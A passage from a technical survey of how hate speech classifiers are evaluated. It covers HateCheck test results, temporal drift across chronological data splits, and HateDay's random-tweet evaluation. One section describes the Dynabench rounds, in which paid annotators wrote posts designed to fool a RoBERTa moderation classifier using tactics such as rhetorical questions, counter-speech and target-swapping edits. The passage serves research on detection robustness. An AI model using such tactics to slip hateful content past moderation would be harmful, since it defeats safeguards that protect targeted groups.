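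The BERT models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so they were not simply reacting to rude words. But they misclassified harmless uses of some slurs, and which slurs depended on the training tweets. The Davidson model wrongly flagged all 15 harmless uses of "queer", while the Founta model got 73% of them right. On a slur reclaimed by Black communities, the Davidson model was right 89.5% of the time and the Founta model was never right. Both models have the same design, so the difference must come mainly from what they learned in fine-tuning.

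Accuracy also varied by target group. On the 421 templates that exist for every group, the Davidson model's accuracy was 35% for women and between 69% and 74% for the other six groups. The Founta model scored 37% for disabled people, 52% for women, 59% for immigrants, and between 69% and 74% for the rest. The Davidson model probably did worse on women because Davidson's annotators often labeled sexist insults "offensive" rather than "hate speech", and those tweets became non-hateful when the labels were merged. Perspective's accuracy was close to 80% for every group.

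### A threat and its denial

One HateCheck function covers threats phrased as a general rule, such as "___ should all be killed". Sentences such as "No ___ deserves to die" name the same groups and mention death but have the opposite meaning. The Davidson model flagged 91% of the threats and 87% of the harmless sentences, and Perspective flagged 100% and 96%. The Founta model flagged a slightly higher share of the harmless sentences (88%) than of the threats (84%).

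A classifier would produce this pattern if it reacted to a group's name near a word about killing or dying and ignored "no". BERT can use "no", because its attention layers can change the vector for "deserves to die" according to the words before it. But few tweets in the training data probably deny a threat, so a classifier can reach a low training loss without learning to use "no" this way.

The Davidson model flagged 79% of neutral mentions, such as "We are a group of ___", so the group's name alone was often enough to trigger it. It flagged 89% of expressions of hatred, only 11 percentage points more than the 78% of friendly mentions it flagged. The Founta model flagged only 41% of neutral mentions, so the violent word probably made it considerably more likely to flag a sentence.

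The training settings may have made these false alarms more common. Because the training data contained few hateful tweets, Röttger and colleagues multiplied the loss on each one by about 16 for Davidson and 19 for Founta, which makes a classifier more likely to flag borderline text. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would separate threats from denials only if the threats had higher scores, and the published flagging rates don't show whether they did.

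### Writing posts to fool RoBERTa

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used people's attempts to fool a classifier as training data. They first trained RoBERTa on 468,928 posts from eleven public datasets, including Davidson and Founta. Twenty trained, paid annotators then wrote posts and labelled each one as hateful or not. They saw immediately whether RoBERTa's prediction matched their label, which helped them find weaknesses to exploit. A post fooled the model if the prediction differed from the correct label, and other annotators checked the labels.

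Vidgen and colleagues collected the posts in four rounds. After about 10,000 posts, they retrained RoBERTa on the old and new data together. The annotators then started again with the new model, which should have been harder to fool in the same ways.

The instructions changed between rounds. In the second round, annotators received 22 suggestions for fooling the model, such as rhetorical questions, personal abuse and counter-speech. From then on, half of the posts were small edits that reversed an existing post's label, for example by changing the target of an attack from Black people to "the local council". Some annotators had begun to reuse templates with different group names, which the model learned too easily, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates. In the last two rounds, annotators based their posts on real hateful content and changed it substantially.

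The finished dataset has 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful. The table shows how many posts in each round fooled the model that the annotators faced.

| Round | Posts | All that fooled the model | Hateful posts that did | Harmless posts that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

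At first the annotators fooled the models more often with harmless posts, which is consistent with the false alarms on HateCheck. Later they fooled them more often with hateful posts. Over the last three rounds, subtle hostility fooled the models 46% of the time, compared with 18% for open threats.

The falling totals are only a rough measure of improvement. Half of the posts in the later rounds were edits that annotators made without seeing the model's answers, so they were probably less well targeted at its weaknesses than the posts in the first round. But the annotators also became more skilled with practice. Fixed test sets allow a fairer comparison, so the next table gives each model's macro-F1 on posts set aside from each round.

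| RoBERTa trained on | Round 1 posts | Round 2 posts | Round 3 posts | Round 4 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 0.448 | 0.544 | 0.661 | 0.609 |
| The same, plus round 1 | 0.902 | 0.661 | 0.629 | 0.609 |
| The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 0.914 | 0.771 | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| The same, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 0.920 | 0.780 | 0.759 | 0.760 |

Training on the first round greatly raised the score on similar posts but did not raise it on the fourth-round posts. Adding the second round raised macro-F1 on the fourth-round posts by 14 points, while adding the third raised it by only about one more. A RoBERTa trained on the second round alone, about 8,000 posts, scored 0.749 on the fourth-round posts, almost as high as the best model in the table, which was also trained on the public datasets and two more rounds. The content of the second round, with its suggestions and reversed labels, therefore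 seems to have mattered more than the number of rounds.

### The rise from 60% to 95% on HateCheck

Vidgen and colleagues also ran their models on HateCheck. The first, trained only on the public datasets, had an accuracy of 60%. This was no better than the BERT models that Röttger and colleagues had trained on one dataset each, so adding several hundred thousand ordinary posts had not improved accuracy. The last model in the table, trained on roughly 25,000 more posts from the annotators, scored 95%. It correctly classified 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones, so the gain did not come merely from flagging more or fewer sentences.

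This is the best evidence that purpose-written examples can fix failures that ordinary data does not. But HateCheck was not an entirely independent test, because the two projects shared two authors and the suggestions for the second round covered many of the same weaknesses, including denials, counter-speech and altered spelling. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, Vidgen and colleagues found 21 matches between the two datasets. Memorising so few examples cannot explain the improvement, but RoBERTa had still been trained on the same kinds of sentence.

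Purpose-written data can also have the problem of prolific authors that Arango and colleagues found in real tweets. In the second round, scores were high when the same annotators wrote posts in both the training and test data, and fell substantially when Vidgen and colleagues kept some annotators' posts out of the training data. They therefore took about half of each test set from annotators with no posts in the training data.

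### What a classifier can learn from the test itself

A classifier trained on a fixed set of test sentences can learn the regularities of that set as new shortcuts. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on part of HateCheck. Accuracy rose sharply on other sentences of the same kinds. It also rose on functions left out of training if related ones remained. For example, a model could improve on denials after training on other uses of negation. When they left out a whole class of related functions, accuracy on that class did not improve.

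Meanwhile, the models' macro-F1 on real tweets fell. A likely reason is that they had learned misleading cues from HateCheck. BERT, for example, had apparently learned to treat spaces between letters as a sign of hate. HateCheck includes sentences spaced this way to test whether a classifier can still recognise hate, but all of them are hateful. One real tweet with the same spacing was a request for a scholarship. BERT gave a 98% probability that it was harmless before the extra training and 1% afterwards.

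The Dynabench data is more varied, and the models trained on it did not fail in this way on ordinary datasets, but they did not do especially well either. Zhang and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model from the project on four other hate speech benchmarks. Its F1 ranged from 66.7% to 82.3% and averaged 75.2%, about 3 points below the RoBERTa trained on thirteen pooled datasets. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) found that the models from later Dynabench rounds did no better than the one from the first round on dated posts from 2017 to 2022.

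Neither collection has a realistic mix of posts. More than half of the posts in each are hateful, whereas hate speech made up 0.02% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2022, according to company figures cited in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (Röttger, 2023). Suppose that 1% of a website's posts are hateful and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 7% of the rest, as the last RoBERTa did on HateCheck. Then 88% of the posts it flags would be harmless. The classifier's false-alarm rate on real posts should be much lower, because few ordinary posts quote or deny hateful statements, but HateCheck can't show how much lower. The HateDay project later found that classifiers also score much higher on HateCheck than on a representative sample of tweets.

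Röttger and colleagues accept much of this. They describe HateCheck as a supplement to testing on real posts and point out that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. A bad result is easier to interpret, since a classifier that flags "No ___ deserves to die" is wrong no matter how rare the sentence is.

### Test sentences written by language models

Language models can write more varied sentences than templates can. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write examples for 24 of the HateCheck functions and a second model to discard those that didn't fit. The filter kept 4,731 of the 5,874 sentences. Human annotators checked a sample of sentences about trans people or no particular group, and agreed with the intended label for 93% of those that had passed the filter.

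The generated sentences exposed failures that the templates had not. HateBERT, fine-tuned on OffensEval tweets, was less accurate on them than on the templates for ten of the thirteen hateful functions. It had scored over 90% on most of HateCheck's openly hostile sentences, but it missed a generated one that described women as objects for men's pleasure without using a slur or swear word.

The result was the opposite for harmless sentences, where HateBERT was less accurate on HateCheck's versions for seven of the eleven functions. It gave HateCheck's harmless sentences an average 63% probability of being hateful, compared with 36% for the generated ones. For hateful sentences, the averages were 91% and 77%. The gap between the two classes was therefore wider on the generated sentences, so some of HateBERT's errors on HateCheck may come from a general tendency to give short, blunt sentences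 high scores.

Test sentences written by language models are less reliable in languages the models handle less well. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides test suites for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, built from both translated templates and sentences written by a language model. Native speakers checked 100 generated sentences per language, and only 72% met all the quality criteria. The most common fault was that a sentence did not test the function it was supposed to. A classifier's low score on such sentences could mean the test is faulty, so results from the checked templates are easier to trust.

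### Whether the tests still separate systems

The overall HateCheck score is no longer very informative about the best English systems. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current large language models on HateCheck's sentences, using written instructions and no fine-tuning. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

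| System | Year of test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Davidson | 2020 | 55.8% |
| BERT trained on Founta | 2020 | 57.0% |
| Perspective | 2020 | 68.9% |
| RoBERTa after three Dynabench rounds | 2021 | 94% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2026 | 95.3% |
| Hy4 Preview | 2026 | 95.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2026 | 96.6% |

The four new models are within 1.3 points of one another, and a RoBERTa with about 125 million parameters came close to them five years earlier. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the new models may have been trained on its sentences.

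Some of their remaining errors come more from how HateCheck defines hate speech than from a lack of ability. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of those were abuse aimed at individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage." The models called these sentences hate speech, but HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group.

Results on individual functions still show differences that are not visible in the total. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it (16%), a much lower rate than that of slightly older models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates on these sentences of 94% for Llama-3, 85% for Flan-T5 and 77% for Mistral, all higher than the BERT models' rates in 2020.

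Results on the matched templates also still differ between target groups. Wang and Song compared how often a model missed a hateful sentence about women and the same sentence about the other six groups. Hy4 missed the version about women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition to the instructions, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce either gap.

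Outside English, even the overall scores still vary widely. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended HateCheck to ten languages, leaving out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. Ng and colleagues tested twelve language models on their own test suites and on earlier suites for Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil. Without fine-tuning, the models' F1 scores on the Tagalog templates ranged from 54% to 83%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in all eight languages, though newer models might score higher. Quoted hate and denials were among the hardest functions, as they had been for BERT.

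Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned nine of the models on up to 5,000 labelled posts per language, most of them from social media. This improved the Tagalog scores of eight models but lowered the Mandarin scores of most. The Mandarin F1 of Google's Gemma fell from 77% to 65%, possibly because the Mandarin tests include disguised spellings that were rare in the training posts.

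## Random and chronological splits: classifiers tested on later posts

To measure how a classifier handles topics and words that appear after its training, researchers can train it on earlier posts and test it on later ones. HateCheck can't measure this because its sentences stay the same from year to year. Most researchers split their data at random rather than by date, which puts posts about the same event in both the training and test data. Suppose five posts mention a scandal and 70% of all posts go into training. For a test post about the scandal, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is $1-0.3^4$, or 99%. The classifier has therefore usually seen the names involved alongside a label, an advantage it lacks for scandals that break after its training.

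### New events and new meanings

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured how much this helps. They used 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, each labelled by whether moderators published or rejected it. They trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments and tested both on the same comments from November 2019 onwards. The classifier trained only on comments from before the test period got an F1 of 0.590. The one trained on comments from the whole 20 months, as in a random split, got 0.632.

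The gap between the two classifiers was 1 to 5 points until February 2020 and 8 to 12 points from March, when the Covid-19 pandemic dominated the news. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the test comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. Both classifiers used counts of common words and word pairs, so the one trained on older comments could not use new words such as "lockdown". BERT can at least break a new word into familiar pieces and use the words around it.

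Justen and colleagues also split the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Training on an earlier block and testing on a later one lowered F1 by up to 31 points, but the reverse caused little or no drop. They suggest this is because news builds on older stories. Comments from 2020 still mention the people and disputes of 2019, but those from 2019 predate the pandemic.

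Old words can also gain new meanings. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) narrowed more than 20,000 entries in lists of abusive words to 19 English words that have gained a derogatory sense without losing their harmless one, among them "snowflake", "ratchet" and "curry". A classifier will miss "snowflake" as an insult if its training data contain only the harmless sense, and may flag a weather report if they contain only the insult. They compared newspapers printed up to 1964 with online posts from 2001 onwards, so their list doesn't show how many such changes happen in the few years a classifier is in use. They did not test any classifiers on the words.

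### Five datasets in four languages

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023), Jin, Mu and colleagues ran the broadest test of BERT and RoBERTa on later posts. They trained the same models on a random and a chronological split of each of five datasets. For the chronological split, they sorted the abusive and harmless posts separately by date, then used the oldest 70% of each class for training, the newest 15% for testing and the rest for validation. This kept the share of abuse the same in training and testing, which rules out label shift as a cause of any drop in performance.

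Two of the datasets contain English tweets, one from Waseem and Hovy and the other from Founta. Classifiers trained on these two differ greatly in how well they transfer to other data. The other datasets contain Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, Spanish tweets labelled for hate speech, and Chinese comments from the social network Weibo labelled for sexism. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the English datasets and, for each of the others, a BERT model pre-trained in that dataset's language. They also trained logistic regression for comparison, which adds up one weight per word and turns the sum into a probability. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent, averaged over five runs.

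| Dataset | Time span | BERT or RoBERTa, random split | BERT or RoBERTa, chronological | Logistic regression, random split | Logistic regression, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (English) | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 79.2 | 63.2 |
| Founta (English) | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| Italian tweets | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 75.4 | 71.7 |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
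| Chinese comments | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 68.5 |

On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, RoBERTa led logistic regression by about 4 points on the random split and 3 points on the chronological one. From the random split to the chronological one, RoBERTa's score fell by about 17 points and logistic regression's by about 16. Pre-training raised scores on later tweets only about as much as on tweets from the same period.

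The other datasets don't show a consistent advantage either. The pre-trained model's lead shrank on the Founta and Spanish tweets but grew from 4.5 to 8.3 points on the Chinese comments. On the Italian tweets, BERT was level with logistic regression on the random split but almost 7 points behind on the chronological one. The Italian result is uncertain because the published scores imply that only about 80 of the 506 test tweets were hateful. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that pre-trained models lost less accuracy than older ones when the source of film reviews changed, but there is little sign of the same benefit here.

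Most of the new errors were missed abuse. Jin and colleagues broke down the results by class for a RoBERTa model that Vidgen and colleagues had trained on eleven public datasets. On Waseem and Hovy's data, this model detected 84% of the abusive tweets in the random test set but only 40% of those in the later one. Its precision on abusive tweets rose slightly, from 83% to 88%, so a moderator who checked only the flagged tweets would not notice the problem.

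This model's macro-F1 fell by 12.9 points, from 87.6 to 74.7, compared with 16.9 points for ordinary RoBERTa. Jin and colleagues conclude that earlier training on hate speech makes a classifier more robust over time. However, the eleven datasets included Founta's tweets and may have included Waseem and Hovy's. If they did, the model had been trained on some of the later test tweets and their labels.

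The random and chronological splits also have different test sets, so a lower score on the chronological split could just mean that the later tweets were harder. Results for OpenAssistant, a 30-billion-parameter text-generating model, suggest that they were not harder in general. Jin and colleagues gave it both test sets with a written instruction and no fine-tuning, to see whether large language models are less affected by time. They expected nearly equal scores because the model was trained after the tweets were collected. On the Waseem and Hovy data, however, its macro-F1 was 64.3 on the random test set and 71.5 on the later one. The later tweets may even have been easier to recognise as abuse, since 8.4% of them contained a swear word, compared with 5.6% in the random test set.

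### One television show and a steady topic

Much of the abuse in the later Waseem and Hovy tweets is about the Australian cooking competition *My Kitchen Rules*. Waseem and Hovy had used the show as a search term, and tweets about it appear in their data only from 2015, around the time the test period begins. In the later test set, "Kat", a contestant's name, has a correlation of 0.55 with the abusive label, while no word in the random test set has a correlation above 0.06.

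The annotators knew the programme and labelled hostile tweets about its female contestants as sexist. One such tweet called Kat "a horrible person" and hoped for her elimination. Classifiers tended to miss tweets like this, probably because they had not learned to connect the name with a woman. They did better when a tweet also contained a word such as "girls" or "her". A good part of the 17-point drop therefore comes from one season of television and the annotators' knowledge of it, and that part is weak evidence of how fast abusive language changes in general.

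Arango and colleagues found that two users wrote most of the hateful tweets, which could be another cause. A random split spreads their tweets across the training and test sets, but a chronological split could put many of one user's tweets in the same set.

Jin and colleagues deleted topic words from the data, most of them names and hashtags from the programme. For the RoBERTa model already trained on hate speech, this cut the gap between scores on the two splits from 12.9 to 9.9 points. The score on later tweets rose by only 0.3 points, and the rest of the change came from a lower score on the random split. Deleting the words therefore mainly removed an advantage that the classifier would not have had in use.

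The Chinese comments cover eight years, yet BERT lost only 0.7 points on them. The collectors searched for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination" rather than current events, and the labels mark only sexism, so the subject changed little. In the newest comments, the words most associated with abuse include "misogyny" and "female manager", which could have appeared in any of the eight years.

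The amount of new vocabulary explains the difference less well. Jin and colleagues measured the overlap between the training and test vocabularies as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in either. Switching from a random to a chronological split lowered this overlap by 0.032 for the Chinese comments and by only 0.017 for the Italian tweets, but BERT lost almost 10 points on the Italian tweets. Whether the new words express the abuse seems to matter more than how many there are. The five datasets also differ in language, size and labels, so it is hard to estimate how much performance a classifier loses per year.

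### Twenty models on posts from 2017 to 2022

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 existing models, including GPT-4o and Perspective, on 3,000 dated English Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, rather than training new ones on early posts. They calculated macro-F1 for each year from 2017 to 2022 and averaged the six figures. Most of the models with a known cut-off had training data from 2021 or later, so the test measures how steady their scores are from year to year, not how well they classify posts written after their training.

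GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.708, and Perspective scored 0.635. The test also included four RoBERTa models from successive rounds of Dynabench. The first-round model scored 0.598, and the next three scored 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592, so the extra rounds did not improve scores on the dated posts.

For most models, F1 on the hateful class fell between 2017 and 2022, while F1 on the harmless class rose. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations of words and fail to recognise newer ones. Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that hateful posts became rarer in the data. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on the hateful class in every year and appears to have labelled every post harmless. If so, its recall on the harmless class is 1 and its precision equals the share $h$ of harmless posts, which gives

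$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 then imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%.

This label shift alone lowers precision, and with it F1 on the hateful class. Judging by its scores, GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in 2017 and wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. With the same two rates in 2022, its F1 would have dropped from 0.76 to 0.64, but it dropped to 0.60. The extra 0.04 could be due to changing language, but it could easily be chance, since the scores also imply that there were only about 120 posts from 2017.

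In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new words directly with 341 pairs of sentences. One version in each pair replaces an ordinary word with a new one of the same meaning, such as "long covid", "doomscrolling" or "ice" for a petrol or diesel car. The correct label should not change, but six of the 20 models gave the two versions different labels in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. Perspective also had the highest macro-F1 on these sentences, 0.707. The RoBERTa from the first Dynabench round again did better than the later ones, changing its label in 3.5% of pairs compared with 5.0% to 6.5%. Some of these changes might have happened with any replacement word, old or new.

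Di Bonaventura and colleagues then ranked the models in both experiments and on four undated benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Undated benchmark | Correlation with dated posts | Correlation with new words |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.19 |

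They conclude that a high score on an undated benchmark doesn't predict a high score over time. The evidence is weak. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, and the interval for the correlation between HateCheck and the dated posts runs from −0.59 to 0.13. The four undated benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another, and with 20 models the interval around a single correlation of that size would also just include zero. The dated posts also come from Singapore and have their own labelling rules, so they differ from the benchmarks in more than date. Still, a strong positive correlation between HateCheck and the dated posts looks unlikely, so a HateCheck score alone is a poor basis for choosing a classifier for current posts.

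### Recent labels and more labels

The most direct remedy is to keep labelling new posts and retrain. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) studied this for an Italian website that has monitored hate speech against immigrants on Twitter since 2018. The website used an SVM trained on 2017 tweets. Florio and colleagues compared an SVM with AlBERTo, a BERT pre-trained on Italian tweets, testing on one month of tweets at a time. They trained each model on either a single month of labelled tweets or a growing history of them.

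Jin and colleagues, summarising the work, note that adding labelled tweets from close to the test month helped AlBERTo a great deal, whereas merely enlarging the training set did not. With a suitable time window, AlBERTo also needed fewer labelled tweets than the SVM. Justen and colleagues report that when both models had only tweets from 2015 to 2017, AlBERTo lost 23 points of F1 over six months of test data and the SVM lost 28. Pre-training reduced the loss somewhat, but a classifier that lost 23 points would still be close to useless for monitoring.

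Because labelling is expensive, Röttger tested in his thesis whether a model could keep up by continuing its pre-training on new, unlabelled text. He first tried posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, but each month's test set had only about 33 hateful posts and the scores varied too much to use. He turned to a related task with plenty of data, predicting which of five political forums on Reddit a comment came from. The comments covered 36 months from March 2017. He continued BERT's pre-training on a million news comments, either from the test month or from all months, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 labelled comments, either from the test month or from all months.

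| Labelled comments | Extra pre-training on text from all months | Extra pre-training on text from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| From all months | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| From the test month | 46.0 | 46.1 |

The figures are average macro-F1 in per cent, and guessing would give 20. Labels from the right month added about 2 points, while unlabelled text from the right month added almost nothing. The unlabelled text did make BERT slightly better at predicting hidden words, mainly names in the news such as that of Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the US Supreme Court in October 2018. But people in several of the forums discussed the same names, so the names did not help to tell the forums apart. Röttger expects newer text to be more useful for hate speech when a new word occurs mostly in hateful posts, as with the slurs against East Asians that spread during the pandemic, but his experiment doesn't test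 this.

The benefit of recent labels also faded quickly. Without extra pre-training, BERT fine-tuned on a single month's labels scored 5.1% higher in that month than BERT fine-tuned on labels from all months, but only 1.1% higher in the following month. This matters because people can label a month's posts only after they appear. Like Justen and colleagues, Röttger found that models did better on past months than on future ones.

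Another option is to keep old labels and train on as many years as possible. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (*ParsHate*, 2026) collected 1,000 Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022 and labelled them for hate speech. They fine-tuned Llama-3, a text-generating model, on tweets from all ten years and compared it with a Llama-3 trained on another Persian dataset that covers 2020 to early 2023. They also tested GPT-5 without fine-tuning. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

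| Test year | Llama-3 trained on 2020–2023 | Llama-3 trained on all ten years | GPT-5, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| 2014 | 57.3 | 66.9 | 56.4 |
| 2015 | 65.2 | 77.3 | 50.6 |
| 2020 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| 2021 | 90.9 | 86.6 | 69.7 |
| 2022 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| All ten years | 74.8 | 79.0 | 68.0 |

Training on all ten years raised the scores for 2013 to 2015 by 6 to 12 points and made no consistent difference from 2020 onwards. Most of the gap between early and late years remained. The model trained on all years still scored 26 points lower on 2013 than on 2022, and GPT-5 scored 31 points lower. The early tweets therefore seem harder for any model. Bokaei and colleagues found that these tweets had a more varied vocabulary, and hateful tweets were also rarer in those years, which tends to lower F1.

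Bokaei and colleagues also trained a separate Llama-3 for each year and tested it on the same year. These models averaged 63.5, compared with 79.0 for the model trained on all years. The gap partly reflects the amount of data, since each single-year model had 800 training tweets and the combined one had 8,000. A Persian version of BERT did even worse with so little data, giving every tweet the same label when trained on any single year from 2013 to 2016. Discarding old labels can therefore do more harm than keeping them if there are few new ones to replace them.

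Bokaei and colleagues split each year's tweets at random, so the training data for the model trained on all ten years included tweets from every test year. Its score of 90.3 on the 2022 tweets therefore doesn't measure how well a classifier trained only on tweets up to 2021 would have done.

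## HateDay: classifiers tested on a random sample of one day's tweets

Even when researchers test classifiers on later posts, they tend to use posts collected with search terms or from a few chosen communities. Moderators have to deal with everything people write, nearly all of which is harmless. Search terms save annotators time, but they miss hateful posts that use none of the listed words, as Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested classifiers on tweets drawn at random from a single day.

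### The sample and the scores

HateDay draws on all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After excluding retweets, it takes a random sample of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries whose users tweet mainly in English (the United States, Kenya, India and Nigeria). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label counted. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

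Tonneau and colleagues then tested up to five public hate speech classifiers per language, most about the size of BERT-base. They also tested Perspective, a classifier trained on labelled comments, and two text-generating models that received only a written instruction. For comparison, they ran the same systems on HateCheck's short test sentences and on a pool of existing academic datasets. Mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

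The table gives average precision for English, in per cent.

| System | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction only | 38.8 | 88.5 | 4.6 |
| Aya 23 8B, instruction only | 36.1 | 87.4 | 3.5 |
| BERT fine-tuned on HateXplain | 47.2 | 74.3 | 2.5 |
| RoBERTa from the last Dynabench round | 55.3 | 98.7 | 4.2 |
| BERTweet fine-tuned on hate speech | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
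| Perspective | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |

(Perspective's score on the academic datasets is 52.9 in the study's more detailed results.)

The RoBERTa model trained on posts written to fool it has the highest HateCheck score but less than half of BERTweet's score on random tweets. Only around 80 of the English tweets (about 0.4%) were hateful, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (2.0 to 6.4 for RoBERTa and 5.1 to 12.9 for BERTweet), so this difference could be chance. In the American sample, however, RoBERTa scored 3.1 and BERTweet 8.2, and the intervals do not overlap. HateCheck scores are therefore a poor guide to which classifier will rank ordinary tweets best.

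The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama and Aya. Average precision is calculated from a ranking, but these models answered only "hateful" or "non-hateful". Tonneau and colleagues asked three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score, which allows only four values. The instruction also did not define hate speech.

### What rarity does to precision

Most of the drop from 87.2% to 9.4% could occur even if the classifiers worked equally well on all three kinds of text. If a classifier has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless posts (its false-positive rate), and the prevalence of hate speech is $\pi$, then

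$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and give it 100,000 posts:

| | 30% of posts hateful | 0.7% of posts hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 27,000 | 630 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 3,500 | 4,965 |
| Precision | 89% | 11% |

For each kind of post, the classifier's error rate is the same in both columns. But when hateful posts are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the harmless ones produces many false alarms. To reach 50% precision when 0.7% of posts are hateful, a classifier with 90% recall could wrongly flag at most 0.63% of harmless posts. That standard is demanding even for people. In HateDay, one of the three annotators disagreed with the other two on 6.4% of tweets, so the average annotator was outvoted on about 2% of all tweets. Many of these disagreements may have been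 about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral.

Average precision falls in the same way. In the earlier example of five comments, the two toxic ones ranked second and third, giving an average precision of 0.58. With ten copies of each harmless comment, the toxic ones would rank eleventh and twelfth, and average precision would fall to 0.13, while ROC AUC would stay at 0.67. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) makes the same point more generally.

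The three HateDay averages also have very different baselines. About 69% of the English HateCheck sentences are hateful, so random guessing would score about 69% there, compared with 0.7% on the average HateDay sample. One English classifier in the study scored 65.9% on HateCheck, which is worse than guessing.

Researchers can correct for the rarity of hateful posts. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends estimating recall and the false-positive rate on a test set, then using the formula to calculate precision at the prevalence expected in use. This works only if the hateful posts in the test set resemble those the classifier will see in use, and the harmless posts do too. Posts collected with search terms don't meet that condition, because even the harmless ones tend to contain hateful words, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary tweets.

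### Rarity and failure on Nigerian tweets

The earlier *NaijaHate* project (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence of how much of the drop is due to the rarity of hateful tweets and how much to a real failure of the classifiers. The researchers labelled a random sample of about 30,000 tweets by Nigerian users, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful. They also labelled 4,012 other tweets for training, selected so that more than a quarter were hateful. Their best classifiers had an average precision of about 83% on held-out tweets from this selected set and 34% on the random sample.

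The rarity of hateful tweets could alone explain that drop. Moderators who read the 1% of random tweets with the highest scores would find 60% of the hateful ones, and those who read the top 10% would find 76%. These figures imply false-positive rates of about 0.9% and 9.9%. If 31% of the tweets were hateful, as is typical of English hate speech datasets, the same recall and false-positive rates would give precision of 97% and 78%. Average precision would be a little over 80%, almost exactly the held-out score. The match may be partly luck, because the harmless tweets in the selected set are probably harder to classify than random ones, and the hateful tweets easier.

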